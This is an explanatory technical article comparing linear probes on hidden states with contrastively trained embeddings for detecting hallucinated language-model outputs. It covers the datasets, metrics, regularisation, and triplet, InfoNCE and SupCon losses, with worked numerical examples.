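# Detecting hallucinated outputs of language models: contrastively trained embeddings compared with linear probes

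## What is a hallucinated output, and what are the two ways of detecting one?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its text tends to read well whether or not it is right. *Large Language Models Hallucination*, a survey by Alansari and Luqman (2025), defines hallucination as fluent text that is "factually inaccurate or unsupported by external evidence", which are two different faults.

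Alansari and Luqman distinguish faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from the source or the user's instructions, from factuality hallucinations, which are false about the world. Suppose a passage gives 1932 as the year a bridge opened, and a model's summary of the passage gives 1923. The summary contradicts its source, which anyone can check by comparing the two. If the passage is right, the summary is also false about the world. But if the passage contains a misprint and the bridge did open in 1923, the summary is true even though its source doesn't support it, and a summary that copied 1932 would have been faithful but false.

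A summary can also go wrong by adding information that isn't in the passage, such as the correct name of the bridge's engineer. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) count such additions as hallucinations in *RAGTruth*, a collection of model responses that human annotators checked against given passages. They do so even when the additions may be true, reasoning that models often get details wrong when they supply them from memory. They mark these cases separately so that users of the data can choose not to count them as hallucinations. Other authors classify hallucinations differently. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) lists several classifications that only partly overlap, and treats the question of how to classify hallucinations as open.

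The labelling rule determines what a detector learns to flag. A detector trained on the labels of Niu and colleagues should flag the engineer's name, while one trained on whether claims are true should not. "Hallucinated output" here covers both unsupported and false claims. A faithful output is one that the source supports. In tests without a source, correct answers take the place of faithful outputs.

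### Hidden states and embeddings

Both kinds of detector work on vectors, which are lists of numbers. A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (Mrykhin and Malykh, 2026) uses three sizes of the open model Qwen3, which have 28, 36 and 64 layers. At each layer, the model recomputes every token's vector using the tokens that came before it. Partway through the layers, the vector at "1923" can therefore depend on the passage as well as on the digits.

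A hidden state is the vector for one token at one layer. In the models that *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) used, it has between 2,048 and 5,120 numbers. The model uses hidden states to predict the next token. This doesn't obviously require a record of whether the text so far is correct, but experiments have shown that hidden states carry usable information about it.

An embedding is a vector that represents a whole text. The simplest way to get one is to take the hidden state of the last token or average the hidden states of all the tokens. Developers also train dedicated text-embedding models to place texts with similar meanings close together. Closeness usually means cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two vectors.

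### The linear probe and the learned embedding

A linear probe leaves the language model unchanged. The experimenter runs labelled outputs through the model, records one vector for each output at a chosen layer, and fits a linear classifier to these vectors. The classifier multiplies each number in a vector by a weight, adds the results, and converts the sum into a probability of hallucination. Rathmayr and colleagues did this with 15,090 labelled responses, averaging the hidden states over the tokens of each response at a middle layer. To check the bridge summary their way, one would give the model the passage followed by the summary, average over the summary's tokens only, and apply the weights. The method needs labels and white-box access, meaning that someone must be able to run the model and read its hidden states. Earlier probes used the hidden states of the model that wrote the text,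 so they could not check commercial models available only through an interface. Rathmayr and colleagues used those of a separate open model, the "observer", which processes the finished text and generates nothing, so their probe needs white-box access only to the observer.

Training a learned embedding changes the vectors themselves, before any classification, until faithful and hallucinated outputs lie in different regions. The training usually minimizes a contrastive loss, which decreases as vectors that belong together move closer and those that don't move apart. In the bridge example, training on many similar cases would have to move the summary with 1932 close to the passage and the summary with 1923 away from it, although the two differ only in the order of two digits. The detector then labels an output using a small classifier or by comparing its vector with a typical vector for each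 class (a prototype).

The choice between the two methods depends on how well the model's hidden states already separate truthful answers from hallucinated ones. Park, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection*, argue that the separation is often poor, because developers train language models to continue text fluently, not to be accurate. Their evidence includes a two-dimensional plot in which truthful and hallucinated answers from an unmodified model overlap heavily. However, the plot reduces thousands of dimensions to two, so a linear classifier may still be able to separate answers that overlap in it. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, argue that more elaborate designs can improve little on a well-fitted linear classifier, at least on the kind of data they tested.

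### What "embedding-based" can mean

Three quite different detectors go by this name, and results for one say little about the others.

The simplest embedding-based method uses a similarity score. A ready-made text-embedding model turns the source and the output into vectors, and the detector flags the output if the two are too far apart. This requires only the texts and some labelled examples to set the threshold. In *The Semantic Illusion*, Sinha (2025) averaged such a score with two other text-matching scores and set the threshold to catch about 95% of hallucinated outputs. The detector raised no false alarms on a test whose wrong answers came from other questions. But it also flagged 88% of the faithful outputs on RAGTruth, and all of them on HaluEval, a set of deliberately plausible errors. The embedding score alone did no better on HaluEval. This may be because a plausible error barely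 changes what a text is about. In the bridge example, a summary that shifts the opening by nine years is still about the same bridge, so its vector stays near that of the passage. Sinha concludes that embedding-based detection is not enough for deployed systems, but these tests used embedding models that had not been trained to detect hallucination.

Yamada and Arase (2025), in *Light-Weight Hallucination Detection using Contrastive Learning for Conditional Text Generation*, fine-tuned RoBERTa, a text encoder (a model that turns text into vectors and does not generate text), with a contrastive loss and an ordinary classification loss. Their detector needs no access to the model that wrote the output, but it cannot judge an answer without a source to compare it with. Its training data must also meet a stricter requirement than a probe's, because each example for the contrastive loss is a triple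 of a source, a faithful output and a hallucinated output. They could build 12,336 training triples from RAGTruth because it has six models' responses to each input, but they could build none from inputs where all six responses were faithful or all six were hallucinated.

Park and colleagues learn a single vector, the Truthfulness Separator Vector, and add it to the language model's hidden states at an intermediate layer without changing the model's weights. They train the vector so that the last token's hidden states at the final layer cluster around two prototypes, one for truthful answers and one for hallucinated answers. Like a probe, the method requires white-box access. It needs only 32 labelled examples, and the rest of its training data consists of unlabelled model outputs, to which it assigns provisional labels.

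The field's terminology does not follow these differences. Alansari and Luqman use "embedding-based" mainly for comparisons between output and source, and classify both the fine-tuned encoder and the Truthfulness Separator Vector as "learning-based" detection. For a comparison with linear probes, those two methods count as learned embeddings, but the ready-made similarity score does not.

### How to score a detector

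Suppose a detector examines 100 summaries, of which 20 are hallucinated, and flags 25.

| | Hallucinated | Faithful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 70 | 75 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are hallucinated, here 15 of 25, or 60%. Recall, which Sinha calls coverage, is the share of hallucinated outputs that the detector flags, here 15 of 20, or 75%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) = 0.67, and is low whenever either is low. The false positive rate is the share of faithful outputs flagged by mistake, here 10 of 80, or 12.5%. Precision also depends on prevalence, the share of all outputs that are hallucinated.

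Unlike these numbers, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on the threshold at which the detector raises a flag. It is the fraction of pairs, each made of one hallucinated and one faithful summary, in which the hallucinated summary has the higher score, with ties counted as half. The 20 hallucinated and 80 faithful summaries make 1,600 pairs, so if the count is 1,440, the AUROC is 0.90. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

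The detector with the higher AUROC can have the lower F1. On the same 2,700 RAGTruth responses, Rathmayr and colleagues' best single probe ranked the responses better than LettuceDetect-large, a fine-tuned text classifier that marks unsupported passages, with an AUROC of 0.894 against 0.864. But the classifier made better yes-or-no decisions at the default threshold of 0.5, with an F1 of 0.792 against 0.763. This makes it hard to compare a study that reports only F1 with one that reports only AUROC.

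### Where the labels come from

Some test sets pair each question with a correct answer and a wrong one, and the model under study processes both instead of generating its own. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions written around common misconceptions, such as what happens to people who crack their knuckles a lot, with reference answers labelled true or false by whether they are literally true about the world. For *HaluEval*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT write 30,000 plausible but wrong counterparts to correct answers, dialogue turns and summaries, and added 5,000 ordinary ChatGPT responses with human labels. One question asks for the party of the man who opened the Royal Spa Centre in 1972; the correct answer is "Conservative" and the invented one is "Labour Party". ChatGPT wrote these counterparts on instruction and then picked the more plausible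 of two candidates, though Sinha describes HaluEval's errors as real hallucinations.

The alternative is to let models answer normally and then label their responses. RAGTruth consists of 17,790 such responses from six models, covering question answering, news summaries and descriptions of businesses written from structured data. Two annotators independently marked the unsupported passages in each response. They agreed on whether a response contained a hallucination in 91.8% of cases, and 43.1% of the responses contained at least one. In one marked error, similar to the bridge date, the recommended time for the best ultrasound pictures is weeks 24 to 30 of pregnancy in the source but weeks 20 to 32 in the response.

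Human annotation on this scale is expensive, so many studies instead check outputs automatically against a reference answer. Mrykhin and Malykh had models answer trivia, arithmetic and medical questions. For trivia, they looked for a matching string of text. For the other two, they compared the final answer, given in a fixed format, with the reference. These checks can mark a correct answer as wrong if its wording is unexpected, and they count arithmetic slips as hallucinations, along with invented facts.

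Pairing a right and a wrong answer to the same question prevents a detector from succeeding merely by recognising which questions are hard. But the model did not generate the wrong answer itself, so the hidden states for that answer may differ from those that accompany the model's own mistakes. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) raised this concern about earlier work on synthetic true and false statements in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* Using more realistic data from two open models, they only partly confirmed the earlier findings, and detection remained difficult on text the models had generated themselves.

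Lee and colleagues ran into the same difficulty in a small pilot with one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on TruthfulQA. On paired answers, a linear probe at the best layer reached an AUROC of 0.943. They then took the direction from the average hidden state of the correct answers to that of the wrong ones, and used it to score 817 answers the model had generated. The AUROC was 0.477, slightly worse than guessing. The corresponding direction in the model's own answers was almost at right angles to the first.

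## How does a linear probe read hallucination off a hidden state?

A linear probe scores an output by how far its hidden state lies along one direction. In the pilot by Lee and colleagues, that direction was the difference between two averages, and the probe failed on answers the model had written itself. For most probes, researchers choose the direction more carefully, but they must first decide which hidden state to use.

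### From a text to one vector

Suppose the model in the bridge example has 32 layers and the summary has 60 tokens. A single run over the passage and the summary then produces 1,920 hidden states for the summary alone. The probe takes a single vector as input, so the experimenter picks a layer and then either uses the hidden state of one token or averages those of several.

The last token is an obvious place for a probe to read the hidden state, because the model computes that state from everything before it. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) used the full stop at the end of simple true and false statements. Hidden states at the final word sometimes grouped by that word instead, so statements ending in "China" formed a cluster whether they were true or false.

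Probing a single token's hidden state works less well for long responses. Rathmayr and colleagues compared the options on 5,000 RAGTruth training responses, repeatedly fitting probes on part of the data and testing them on the rest. Across four models, averaging the hidden states of all the response's tokens gave AUROCs of 0.733 to 0.803, while using only the second-last token gave 0.632 to 0.703. An unsupported detail can occur anywhere in a long response, and the last few hidden states probably contain little information about it.

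Probing the last token of the prompt, just before the response begins, gave about 0.52. A probe there could hardly do better, because RAGTruth has six responses to each prompt and the hidden state at that token is the same for all six. Mrykhin and Malykh nevertheless predicted errors from this position on trivia and arithmetic questions, using an extended probe described below. Some questions are harder than others, and a detector can use that difference before any answer is generated.

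The best layer to probe is usually in the middle of the model or somewhat later. The usual explanation is that early layers still represent mostly the words themselves, while the last layers prepare the next token. Rathmayr and colleagues got their best results just past the midpoint, and their AUROC was 0.05 to 0.08 lower at the final layer. Mrykhin and Malykh's best layers were typically 7 to 11 layers from the end. Because the best layer varies with the model and the data, experimenters should choose it without using the test set, since picking the layer with the highest test score overstates the probe's performance.

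The last step before fitting is to standardise the vectors. For each of the thousands of numbers in a hidden state, the experimenter subtracts its training average and divides by its standard deviation, so that all vary on the same scale.

### Three ways to choose the direction

The probe converts a hidden state h into a probability of hallucination:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

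Here w·h is the weighted sum of the numbers in h, and b shifts the total. A total of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a total of 2 gives 0.88, and a total of −2 gives 0.12. Two hidden states that differ only in a direction perpendicular to w get the same probability. Since b doesn't affect the ranking, the probe's AUROC depends only on the direction of w.

The simplest choice of direction for the probe is the mean shift, d = μ₁ − μ₀, where μ₁ is the average hidden state of hallucinated outputs and μ₀ is that of faithful ones. Computing it takes no optimisation, but it doesn't account for how widely the hidden states in each class vary around their average.

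Fisher's discriminant corrects for the scatter by using the direction w = Σ⁻¹d, where Σ is the within-class covariance matrix. Σ describes how much each number varies among outputs of the same class and how pairs of numbers vary together. Multiplying d by Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to noisier numbers.

Suppose that a hidden state had only two numbers, that the class averages differed by 1 in each, so that d = (1, 1), and that the numbers varied independently within each class, with variances 4 and 0.25. If the scores follow normal distributions, then

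AUROC = Φ( w·d / √(2 wᵀΣw) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The numerator is the average gap between a hallucinated and a faithful score, and the denominator is the standard deviation of that gap.

Along d, the gap between the average scores is 1 + 1 = 2 and the variance of the scores is 4 + 0.25 = 4.25. The AUROC is Φ(2/√8.5) = Φ(0.69), or about 0.75. Fisher's direction is (1/4, 1/0.25) = (0.25, 4). Along it, the gap is 0.25 + 4 = 4.25 and the variance is again 4.25, so the AUROC is Φ(4.25/√8.5) = Φ(1.46), or about 0.93. The averages are equally far apart in both numbers, but Fisher's direction gives the second 16 times the weight because its scatter is smaller.

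In this example, standardising first and then using the mean shift would come close, at about 0.92, but only because the two numbers vary independently. The numbers in real hidden states are correlated, and standardising equalises their scales without removing the correlations.

Logistic regression, the third method, doesn't compute a covariance matrix. It searches for the w and b that minimise a loss over n labelled outputs:

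L(w, b) = −(1/n) Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + λ‖w‖²

The label yᵢ is 1 for a hallucinated output and 0 for a faithful one. The first part grows when the probe gives a high probability to the wrong class. The second part is the L2 penalty, which grows with the squared length of w, and λ sets its strength. The penalty applies equally to every weight, so the vectors need standardising first. Otherwise a number measured on a large scale would need only a small weight, which would add little to the penalty.

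Marks and Tegmark proved that logistic regression without a penalty finds Fisher's direction if the data are unlimited and both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance. Real data meet neither condition, and the methods give different results on them. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compares probes on true and false statements. Logistic regression and another trained linear classifier were the most accurate, and the mean shift did reasonably well.

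### Why thousands of dimensions call for a penalty

The covariance matrix of two numbers has three distinct entries, but for a hidden state of 4,096 numbers it has about 8.4 million. A typical study has only a few hundred or a few thousand outputs from which to estimate them. When there are fewer outputs than dimensions, the estimated matrix has no inverse.

With somewhat more outputs, the inverse exists but is unreliable. In a direction where the two classes don't really differ, the averages in a small sample might differ by 0.05 by chance, and the variance might come out as 0.001. Fisher's formula would then assign a weight of 0.05/0.001 = 50, more than ten times the weight of the informative number in the example above. Some such directions almost certainly exist among thousands of dimensions.

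Logistic regression without a penalty has a similar problem. When there are more dimensions than training outputs, some hyperplane will almost always separate the two classes perfectly, even if the labels are random. Scaling up w along that separating direction then always reduces the loss further, so the optimization never converges.

The penalty discourages large weights, so the probe gives weight to a direction only if doing so improves the fit across many outputs. As λ becomes very large, w shrinks and its direction approaches the mean shift d. With λ near zero, the probe can fit any chance pattern in the sample. A good value lies in between. On paired answers, Lee and colleagues measured AUROCs of 0.834 for the mean shift, 0.928 for logistic regression without a penalty, and 0.952 for logistic regression with a strong penalty.

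Rathmayr and colleagues showed how much the setting matters by fitting probes on the full RAGTruth training set with their software's default penalty. They first used the full hidden states, then reduced each to 512 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the combinations of numbers that vary most.

| Model | Numbers in a hidden state | Test AUROC, full hidden state | Test AUROC, reduced to 512 |
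|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 2,048 | 0.851 | 0.879 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3,584 | 0.810 | 0.884 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 0.786 | 0.888 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 5,120 | 0.801 | 0.894 |

The smallest model gave the best probe on the full hidden states. The largest model's probe reached an AUROC of 0.9995 on its training data but only 0.801 on new responses, so it had largely memorised the training set. Reducing the dimensions reversed the ranking. Keeping the full hidden states and choosing a better penalty worked slightly better still, with AUROCs of 0.886 to 0.900. A linear probe may therefore perform poorly only because its penalty was not tuned.

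### The first probes for false statements

Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced linear probes in 2016 to study what the layers of a neural network encode. Later work on hallucination usually starts from *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023). Its classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers, although Lee and colleagues describe it as logistic regression.

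Azaria and Mitchell assembled 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, such as cities, animals and chemical elements. They trained the classifier on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so that it couldn't succeed by learning facts about the test topic. At the best layer, the classifier averaged 71% accuracy across topics with OPT-6.7b and 83% with Llama 2 7B, where guessing gives 50%. The same classifier trained on embeddings from BERT, an older text encoder, reached only 54%.

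Azaria and Mitchell also had OPT-6.7b write 245 factual sentences, which three people checked. Accuracy fell to between 56% and 64%, depending on the layer. This was partly due to the threshold, as the classifier labelled about 70% of the sentences true when about half were. When they set the threshold using some of these sentences, the best layer reached 71% on the rest. The best layer also changed from the 20th to the 28th of 32, which they could not explain.

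### Supplied answers and a model's own answers

Linear probes score far higher on answers that a benchmark supplies. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, Aiersilan (2026) tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, compressed to four bits per weight to fit on a consumer graphics card. Each of four datasets provided 400 items, half true and half false. Aiersilan trained a separate probe on the last token's hidden state at each layer.

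At the best layer, AUROC was 0.904 to 0.915 on TruthfulQA and 0.921 to 0.960 on FEVER, a set of claims that Wikipedia supports or refutes. It was at least 0.997 on HaluEval's questions and on a synthetic set of simple facts. On the three natural-language datasets, the best layers for linear probes were 13 to 18 of 32 for Llama and Mistral, and 19 to 20 of 28 for Qwen.

These figures are probably somewhat high. Each test set held only about 80 items, and Aiersilan appears to have picked the best layer by its test score, but estimates that using a fixed layer would lower the figures by at most 0.02. The 400-item synthetic set must contain repeats, because it draws on 78 facts with one true and one false item each, which gives only 156 distinct items. Some test items may therefore have appeared in the training data, which is a more serious weakness.

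Aiersilan also trained a neural network with two hidden layers on the same hidden states. Its AUROC was within 0.01 of the linear probe's in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. This suggests that a flat boundary is enough, although a network has little chance of learning a curved one from 280 training items. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (Liang and Wang, 2025) found a clearer advantage for a network when scoring individual tokens in long answers.

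Mrykhin and Malykh tested the linear probe on the models' own answers. Its AUROC ranged from 0.514 on medical questions to 0.821 on arithmetic, both with the smallest model. The studies differ in too many ways to attribute the whole gap to who wrote the answers, but its direction agrees with what Azaria and Mitchell found.

To improve on the plain probe, Mrykhin and Malykh's Prompt Embedding Probe inserts a few learned vectors into the model's input, like extra tokens. Training adjusts these vectors together with w and b, while the language model's weights stay fixed. Five vectors of 4,096 numbers would bring the total to 24,577 trainable numbers. The method lies between a linear probe and a learned embedding because it changes the hidden states to suit the task but uses an ordinary classification loss.

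The extended probe reliably beat the linear probe in eight of nine cases, by 0.027 to 0.113 AUROC. Training it takes much longer than fitting a plain probe, at about 85 minutes of GPU time in one typical case and 27 hours in the longest. Neither method did well when trained on two sets of questions and tested on the third. The linear probe scored between 0.51 and 0.57, and the extended probe between 0.52 and 0.63.

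Some of the gain may come from a weak baseline. Mrykhin and Malykh fitted the linear probe with the default penalty, which lowered AUROC by up to about 0.1 in Rathmayr and colleagues' experiments. On trivia questions, the linear probe stayed near 0.76 as the model grew from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, while the extended probe rose from 0.793 to 0.868. A penalty too weak for longer hidden states would produce this pattern, though other causes could too.

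### Probing a model that did not write the text

*A Single Direction of Truth* (O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues, 2025) tested a probe on an observer model before Rathmayr and colleagues did, using news summaries. For each summary, a GPT-4.1 model wrote a sentence that either kept strictly to the article or included an invented detail. The observer, Gemma-2-9B, processed the article and the summary, and the probe used the hidden state at the final full stop.

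On two news collections of 1,000 examples each, the probe reached F1 scores of 0.99 and 0.97. The best alternative, which measures a model's attention to the source, scored 5 to 8 points lower. A probe trained on one collection worked nearly as well on the other. On short stories whose last sentence contradicts an earlier fact, F1 was only 0.75. O'Neill and colleagues caution that sentences written on request may contain traces that real hallucinations lack.

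Rathmayr and colleagues, who knew of no earlier probe of this kind, used RAGTruth's naturally written responses instead. Their Grounding Probes, the reduced versions in the table above, reached AUROCs of 0.879 to 0.894, depending on the observer. The smallest observer took 60 milliseconds per response, and the largest took 198. Averaging the largest observer's score with that of LettuceDetect-large, the fine-tuned text classifier, raised AUROC to 0.924, so the two detectors make partly different mistakes.

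The pooled score is somewhat inflated because GPT-4 hallucinated in 9.3% of its test responses and Mistral-7B in 55.8%, so a detector gains by recognising which model's style a response has. When AUROC was calculated separately for each of the six generating models and then averaged, the best probe scored 0.857. The probe doesn't depend much on having seen a particular generator, since leaving one out of the training data changed AUROC by no more than about 0.02 to 0.03. Summaries were the hardest task, with an AUROC of 0.770 to 0.838.

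Mrykhin and Malykh found something similar with their extended probe. The best detector was usually the one attached to the largest model, whichever model had written the answers.

### What a good score shows

A high AUROC on new data shows that a linear classifier can recover the labels from the hidden states, but not that the model uses this information when it writes or judges text. Rathmayr and colleagues asked the observer models whether each response contained anything unsupported. The answers gave AUROCs of 0.418 to 0.728, far below those of the probes on the same models. The comparison favours the probes, which were trained on thousands of labelled examples, while the observers got a single untuned prompt. Still, the hidden states clearly held information that the models' answers didn't reflect.

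Researchers test whether a model uses a direction by changing the hidden states along it and observing the output. Marks and Tegmark did this with false statements about the meanings of Spanish words, using probes trained on statements about cities. They added a probe's direction to the hidden states and measured how far the model moved toward labeling the statement true. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model became as confident as it is about true statements. In LLaMA-2-13B, the direction from logistic regression scored 0.13 and the mean shift scored 0.77, although the two classified the statements about equally well. In the larger LLaMA-2-70B, the scores were 0.55 and 0.58.

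The two-number example suggests how this can happen. Fisher's direction almost ignores the first number because it is noisy, even though that number accounts for half of the difference between the class averages. A direction can therefore classify very well and still leave out much of what the model responds to.

O'Neill and colleagues added their probe's direction to a smaller Gemma model as it began to write summaries. A strong push toward hallucination led to hallucinations in 86% of summaries. An equally strong push the other way brought the rate to 35%, but 84% of those summaries were repetitive. The direction affects what the model writes, but the second rate may be lower partly because repetitive summaries have less room for invented content.

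A probe might also score well because it has learned the task itself, with little help from the representation. To check for this in part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word a random tag, the same wherever the word occurred, and trained a second probe on these tags. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, while a small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The network could memorise random tags almost as well as it learned real ones, so its accuracy is weaker evidence of what the hidden states encode. Accuracy on random tags also depends on the representation, since in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) it fell substantially when the language model's weights were random.

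Random labels are a narrower test for hallucination. Whole outputs, unlike words, seldom recur in new text, so memorising their labels doesn't help on the test set. Lee and colleagues got the expected AUROC of 0.500 with random labels, which rules out some procedural errors, such as scoring a probe on its own training data. It can't rule out that a probe relies on a shortcut such as output length. If hallucinated outputs tend to be longer, shuffling removes the labels' link with length as well as with hallucination.

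A more careful control shuffles the labels but keeps the suspected shortcut intact. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict success from hidden states at different positions in a text, and success is more common at some positions than at others. The control shuffles labels only among hidden states at the same position, so a probe trained on the shuffled labels can still exploit those differences. The real probes beat it by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for the other. For RAGTruth, the equivalent control would shuffle labels among responses by the same generator. Rathmayr and colleagues ran a related check by comparing only responses of similar length, and their best probe's AUROC fell from 0.894 to 0.881.

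## How does a contrastive loss build an embedding that separates the two?

A linear probe looks for the best direction through fixed hidden states, whereas contrastive training adjusts the network that produces the vectors.

Training uses small batches of labelled examples. An encoder network turns each text in a batch into an embedding. The loss is a formula that computes one number from the positions of these embeddings, and training adjusts the encoder's weights slightly to lower that number. Every contrastive loss compares one embedding, the anchor, with a positive that should end up close to it and with one or more negatives that should end up further away.

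### Which texts attract each other

Researchers have assigned these roles in hallucination data in two ways. In one, Yamada and Arase use the source as the anchor, a faithful output as the positive and a hallucinated output as the negative. The loss compares each output only with its own source, so outputs for different sources do not directly affect each other.

The other design compares outputs only with each other, not with the source. Each output in a batch serves in turn as the anchor, with outputs that share its label as positives and all others as negatives. *Leveraging Graph Structures to Detect Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Nonkes, Agaronian and colleagues, 2024) trains a small network this way on BERT embeddings of true and misleading statements about biomedical questions. It assumes that hallucinations resemble each other regardless of the question.

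That is a strong assumption, because nothing in the sentence "The bridge opened in 1923" marks it as wrong. An encoder that receives only this sentence can classify it correctly only if its weights store the date, or if false sentences differ in some other way, such as style. Nonkes and colleagues left TruthfulQA out of their tests because judging its answers requires the questions. The design is more plausible when the embedding starts from the hidden states of a language model that has already processed the source, since those states can reflect how the output compares with the source. CLAP, a detector that Lee and colleagues tested, applies a supervised contrastive loss to hidden states from many layers.

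### The triplet loss

Yamada and Arase's loss takes one anchor a, one positive p and one negative n:

L = max(0, α + d(a, p) − d(a, n)), where d(x, y) = 1 − cos(x, y)

The cosine distance d is 0 for two vectors that point the same way, 1 for vectors at right angles and 2 for opposite vectors. The margin α sets how much further away the negative has to be than the positive.

Suppose the bridge passage has a cosine of 0.8 with the faithful summary and 0.7 with the hallucinated one. The distances are 0.2 and 0.3, so the hallucinated summary is only 0.1 further away. With a margin of 1, the loss is 1 + 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.9. The loss reaches zero, and the triple stops contributing to the training, only when the hallucinated summary is at least 1 further from the passage than the faithful one. If the faithful summary stays where it is, the hallucinated one has to move to a distance of 1.2, slightly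 past a right angle.

Yamada and Arase set the margin to 1.0 for RoBERTa and 0.5 for Phi-3.5-mini, a small language model, though the choice of margin had little effect on detection. Before training, the distances from outputs to their sources fell within a narrow range and were nearly the same for faithful and hallucinated outputs. After training, the two distributions of distances had clearly separate peaks.

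*FaceNet* (Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, 2015) used the triplet loss to recognise faces, with a margin of 0.2 in squared straight-line distance. For vectors of length 1, that distance is twice the cosine distance, so the margin equals 0.1 in cosine distance, a tenth of the margin that Yamada and Arase used with RoBERTa.

Their main difficulty was choosing the triples. Many negatives are already far enough away, and their triples only slow training. But when Schroff and colleagues always chose the hardest negatives, training could end in representation collapse, with the same output for every face. The formula suggests that this happens because a negative closer than the positive makes the loss larger than α, and moving all embeddings to one point reduces it to exactly α. They therefore preferred negatives that were further away than the positive but still inside the margin. Hallucination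 triples probably need less selection, because both outputs respond to the same source and start out at similar distances from it.

### From one negative to many

A triple gives the anchor only one negative at a time. InfoNCE, a loss from *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018), compares it with N candidates at once, of which exactly one is the positive. In its usual form,

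L = −log [ exp(cos(a, p)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(a, xⱼ)/τ) ]

where the sum runs over all N candidates x₁ to x_N, including the positive, and the temperature τ is a small positive number. The fraction is the probability of picking the positive out of the N candidates, if closer candidates are more likely picks. The loss is the ordinary cross-entropy for that choice.

Negatives are necessary because an encoder trained only to pull positive pairs together could give every input the same vector, as *Data-Efficient Image Recognition with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2019) points out. Under InfoNCE, a constant vector makes all N candidates equally likely and gives a loss of log N, no better than guessing.

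InfoNCE doesn't require labels, because the positive can be, for example, an altered copy of the same image. Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning*, extended it to labelled data with the SupCon loss. For anchor i,

Lᵢ = −(1/|P(i)|) Σ_{p in P(i)} log [ exp(zᵢ·z_p/τ) / Σ_{a in A(i)} exp(zᵢ·z_a/τ) ]

Here zᵢ is the anchor's embedding, scaled to length 1 so that the product zᵢ·z_p is a cosine. A(i) is the set of all other examples in the batch, P(i) is the subset with the anchor's label, and |P(i)| is the size of that subset. Khosla and colleagues sum the losses of all anchors in the batch, while *Probabilistic Variational Contrastive Learning* (2025) averages them, which changes only the scale of the loss.

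The formula above is one of several possible extensions. Khosla and colleagues also tried averaging over the positives inside the logarithm, but training with that version gave 67.4% accuracy on ImageNet, a large image collection, compared with 78.7% for the version above. They supported their choice with an analysis of the gradients, though *SINCERE* (2023) describes the main justification for SupCon as its empirical success.

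### SupCon by hand

Take a hallucinated summary as the anchor, in a small batch with one other hallucinated output and two faithful ones. The temperature is 0.1.

| Compared with | Cosine | exp(cosine/0.1) | Share of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.8 | 2,981.0 | 0.730 |
| Nearer negative | 0.7 | 1,096.6 | 0.268 |
| Further negative | 0.2 | 7.4 | 0.002 |

The third column adds up to 4,085.0, and the loss is −log(0.730), or about 0.315. Khosla and colleagues' derivation of the gradient shows that each negative pushes the anchor away in proportion to its share of that total, so the nearer negative supplies about 99% of the push. Removing the further one would lower the loss only to 0.313.

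This concentration comes from the temperature. Dividing cosine similarities by 0.1 before exponentiating them turns a difference of 0.5 into a factor of e⁵, or about 148. At a temperature of 1, the factor would be only 1.6, and the nearer negative would supply 62% of the push. Khosla and colleagues found that 0.1 worked best for their image networks and that the right temperature improved accuracy by nearly 3%. Extremely low temperatures made training numerically unstable.

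A low temperature seems well suited to slight errors, because a faithful summary and one with two digits swapped are near neighbours that training should push apart. But it also gives weight to labelling mistakes. If an automatic check marks a correct answer as hallucinated because of its wording, that answer probably lies among the faithful ones, and the loss pushes it strongly away from them. Schroff and colleagues avoided searching their whole training set for the hardest examples partly because mislabelled faces would have dominated the selection.

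With several positives, the loss can push the anchor away from one of them. Suppose the batch also contains a second positive at a cosine of 0.5. The close positive then has a share of 0.704 and the distant one 0.035, and the loss is the average of 0.351 and 3.351, or 1.851. The pull towards each positive is 1/|P(i)| minus its share. This is 0.5 − 0.035 = 0.465 for the distant positive and 0.5 − 0.704 = −0.204 for the close one, so the anchor moves away from the close positive. The loss is lowest when all positives are equally close. With two positives it is at least log 2, or 0.69, because they can't each have more than half of the total.

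Khosla and colleagues used batches of up to 6,144 images from 1,000 classes, which gave each anchor about 13 positives, including altered copies. Accuracy rose from 69.3% with one positive to 78.5% with all of them. With only two classes, if both are equally common, a batch of 256, the size Nonkes and colleagues used, gives each anchor 127 positives and 128 negatives.

Khosla and colleagues show that, with one positive and one negative, SupCon approximates a triplet loss with a margin of 2τ in squared distance, where τ is the temperature. At a temperature of 0.1, the margin is 0.2, the value that Schroff and colleagues chose. Once the margin is met, the triplet loss is zero, but SupCon still decreases slightly as the gap widens.

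### Attraction to class prototypes

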